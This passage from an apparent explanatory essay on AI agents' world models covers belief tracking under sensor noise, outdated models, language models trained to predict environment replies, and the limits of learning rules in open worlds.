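| Calculated probabilities | 38 | 1.45 | 3.06 |
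| Its own written belief | 32 | 0 | −12.00 |
| The latest reading only | 32 | 0 | −12.00 |

The version with a written belief opened a door on its first turn in every game. It never had a second reading to combine with the first, so the experiment can't show that it combined readings badly. The probabilities changed the decision to keep listening. GPT-4o may have been more cautious on seeing "0.85" than on reading its own description. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned a version that would put the calculated belief into words, which would have tested this, but they had no budget to run it.

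The difference of six games could also be chance. In a second run with the same settings, the engine won 21 of 25 games, or 84 percent, and its average return was −9.23. The paper describes the engine's return in the main test as reliably different from zero, but the reported interval, −4.41 to 8.24, includes zero. On a larger task, a simulated network with 64 possible hidden states, the written belief had the higher average return, but the intervals overlapped too much for either version to be clearly better.

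The arithmetic is still the right way to combine readings when the model of the world is correct. But the engine doesn't have to find that model, because Chattopadhayay and Halder give it the exact probabilities for the sensor and for every action. They write that none of its guarantees hold if the model is wrong.

### When the model of the world goes out of date

Suppose the sensor wears out and is right only 60 percent of the time, but the engine still uses 85 percent in its calculations. After two "left" readings, the engine calculates the probability of "left" as 0.97 when it should be 0.69. An agent that then opens the right-hand door loses about 24 points on average.

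The engine checks for a wrong model by flagging any observation that is impossible under the model. That check would never flag anything here, because both readings are always possible. The belief can't reveal the problem either, because ten "left" readings and ten "right" ones return it to exactly 0.5, the same as no readings at all. A sensor that is right 85 percent of the time would split evenly over 20 readings only about once in 5,000 attempts. The even split is therefore evidence that the model is wrong, but the belief doesn't record it.

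An agent that may have to revise its rules therefore has to keep some of its history, however good its belief is. The model in BeliefTrack similarly needed old evidence to restore an option that a mistaken report had ruled out. The engine's software logs every reading, so a second program could compare the log with the expected error rate. Chattopadhayay and Halder also suggest treating the sensor's accuracy as one more unknown in the belief. The agent could then learn a fixed but unknown accuracy, but this would require much more computation. For a world that changes over time, they propose adding a model of the changes or giving old evidence less weight.

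Pinductor does keep its record and revises its rules after each episode. But revision can make a correct program wrong even when the world hasn't changed, as happened with three block programs.

### Predicting the next line of text

A language model can also act as the transition model, reading the history and the latest action and predicting what the environment will return. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, trained two small models to do this in text environments. The better one on ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the exact reply 99.87 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only three examples, got 77 percent of replies right.

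In ALFWorld, however, the model also received the simulator's full starting state, including what was inside closed drawers, so it had to follow changes but didn't have to guess what was hidden.

To test longer sequences, Li and colleagues had agents act in the world the model predicted, then repeated the same actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the repeated actions succeeded 96 percent as often as actions the agents chose in the real environment. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the ratio was 67 percent because the model couldn't reproduce the store's search results. When it started from real search results, the model could follow what a shopper did, and the ratio with GPT-4o as the agent rose from 56 percent to nearly 100.

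*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) extends the approach to seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web searches and phone apps. Its larger model scored 58.7 out of 100 when a judge compared its predictions with the real output, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities the judge scored. Scores were lowest for web search, where the best was under 38.

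These models keep no state apart from the text. To predict the next reply, they have to work out the current state from the history, just as the agent does. In one terminal session, the Qwen model had to predict how many bytes a file contained, which a program with access to the file could compute in one line of code. The model went back to the file's contents earlier in the history, counted the characters one by one, including line breaks, and got the right answer, 53.

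On the other hand, nobody has to list the variables for a text predictor in advance. It can produce a plausible error message from a mail server no one has described to it. No program of reasonable size could contain all the web pages a search might return.

A predictor is also more useful for looking one step ahead than for replacing the environment, because the real result then corrects it. The Qwen Team found signs of this when they trained a model to predict replies and then used it as an agent. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would route a message before checking whether the recipient existed, so the model kept changing the routing. Afterwards it predicted the correct order, added the recipients to the server's list and solved the task. Across many such tasks, the share of its explicit predictions that came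 true rose from 70 to 78 percent. Xie and colleagues had found that GPT-4 did not always apply the preconditions it had learned, and this kind of training may help a model apply them.

### What an open world may not supply

FLUX needed complete written rules. An agent in an open world may find rules that look complete but describe something else. If Gemini had compiled a guide to *FireRed* into a simulator and used it to plan in *Pokémon Blue*, the simulator would have included a guard who wants Tea. It would have tracked the player's items perfectly, but Gemini would still have gone looking for the Tea. Correct rules can also fail to describe what happens on a particular machine. A correct model of the Windows commands would have predicted, as Gemini did, that Gupta's files were in the new folder on his desktop. But the model's prediction would have been definite enough for the harness to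 check against a listing of the desktop.

Pinductor and the Belief-State Engine both need a fixed set of variables. Someone has to decide that a state consists of a grid, a position, a direction and an object in hand. If a household robot's program has no field for whether the floor is wet, refinement cannot add one, because the language model can change only the functions that use the fields. Even with the right fields, there can be too many possible states to track. Easy Minesweeper has 120 possible layouts of mines, and the hard version has about 150 billion. Six and colleagues tracked 80 guesses at a time, and on the hard version the agent won no games even with the true rules.

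Learning rules from experience also takes repeated trials, including failed ones. For the grid worlds, Six and colleagues included failures in the recorded episodes because a record of successes might never show what lava does. Li and colleagues used at least 40,000 recorded episodes for most of their environments and also kept the failures. A robot in someone's home can't ruin a microwave several times to learn what metal does inside it, so it has to get that rule from what people have written. For ordinary actions, it will mostly have records of successes. The recorded episodes in the block task were also of this kind, and they weren't enough to determine the rule at the edge of the row.
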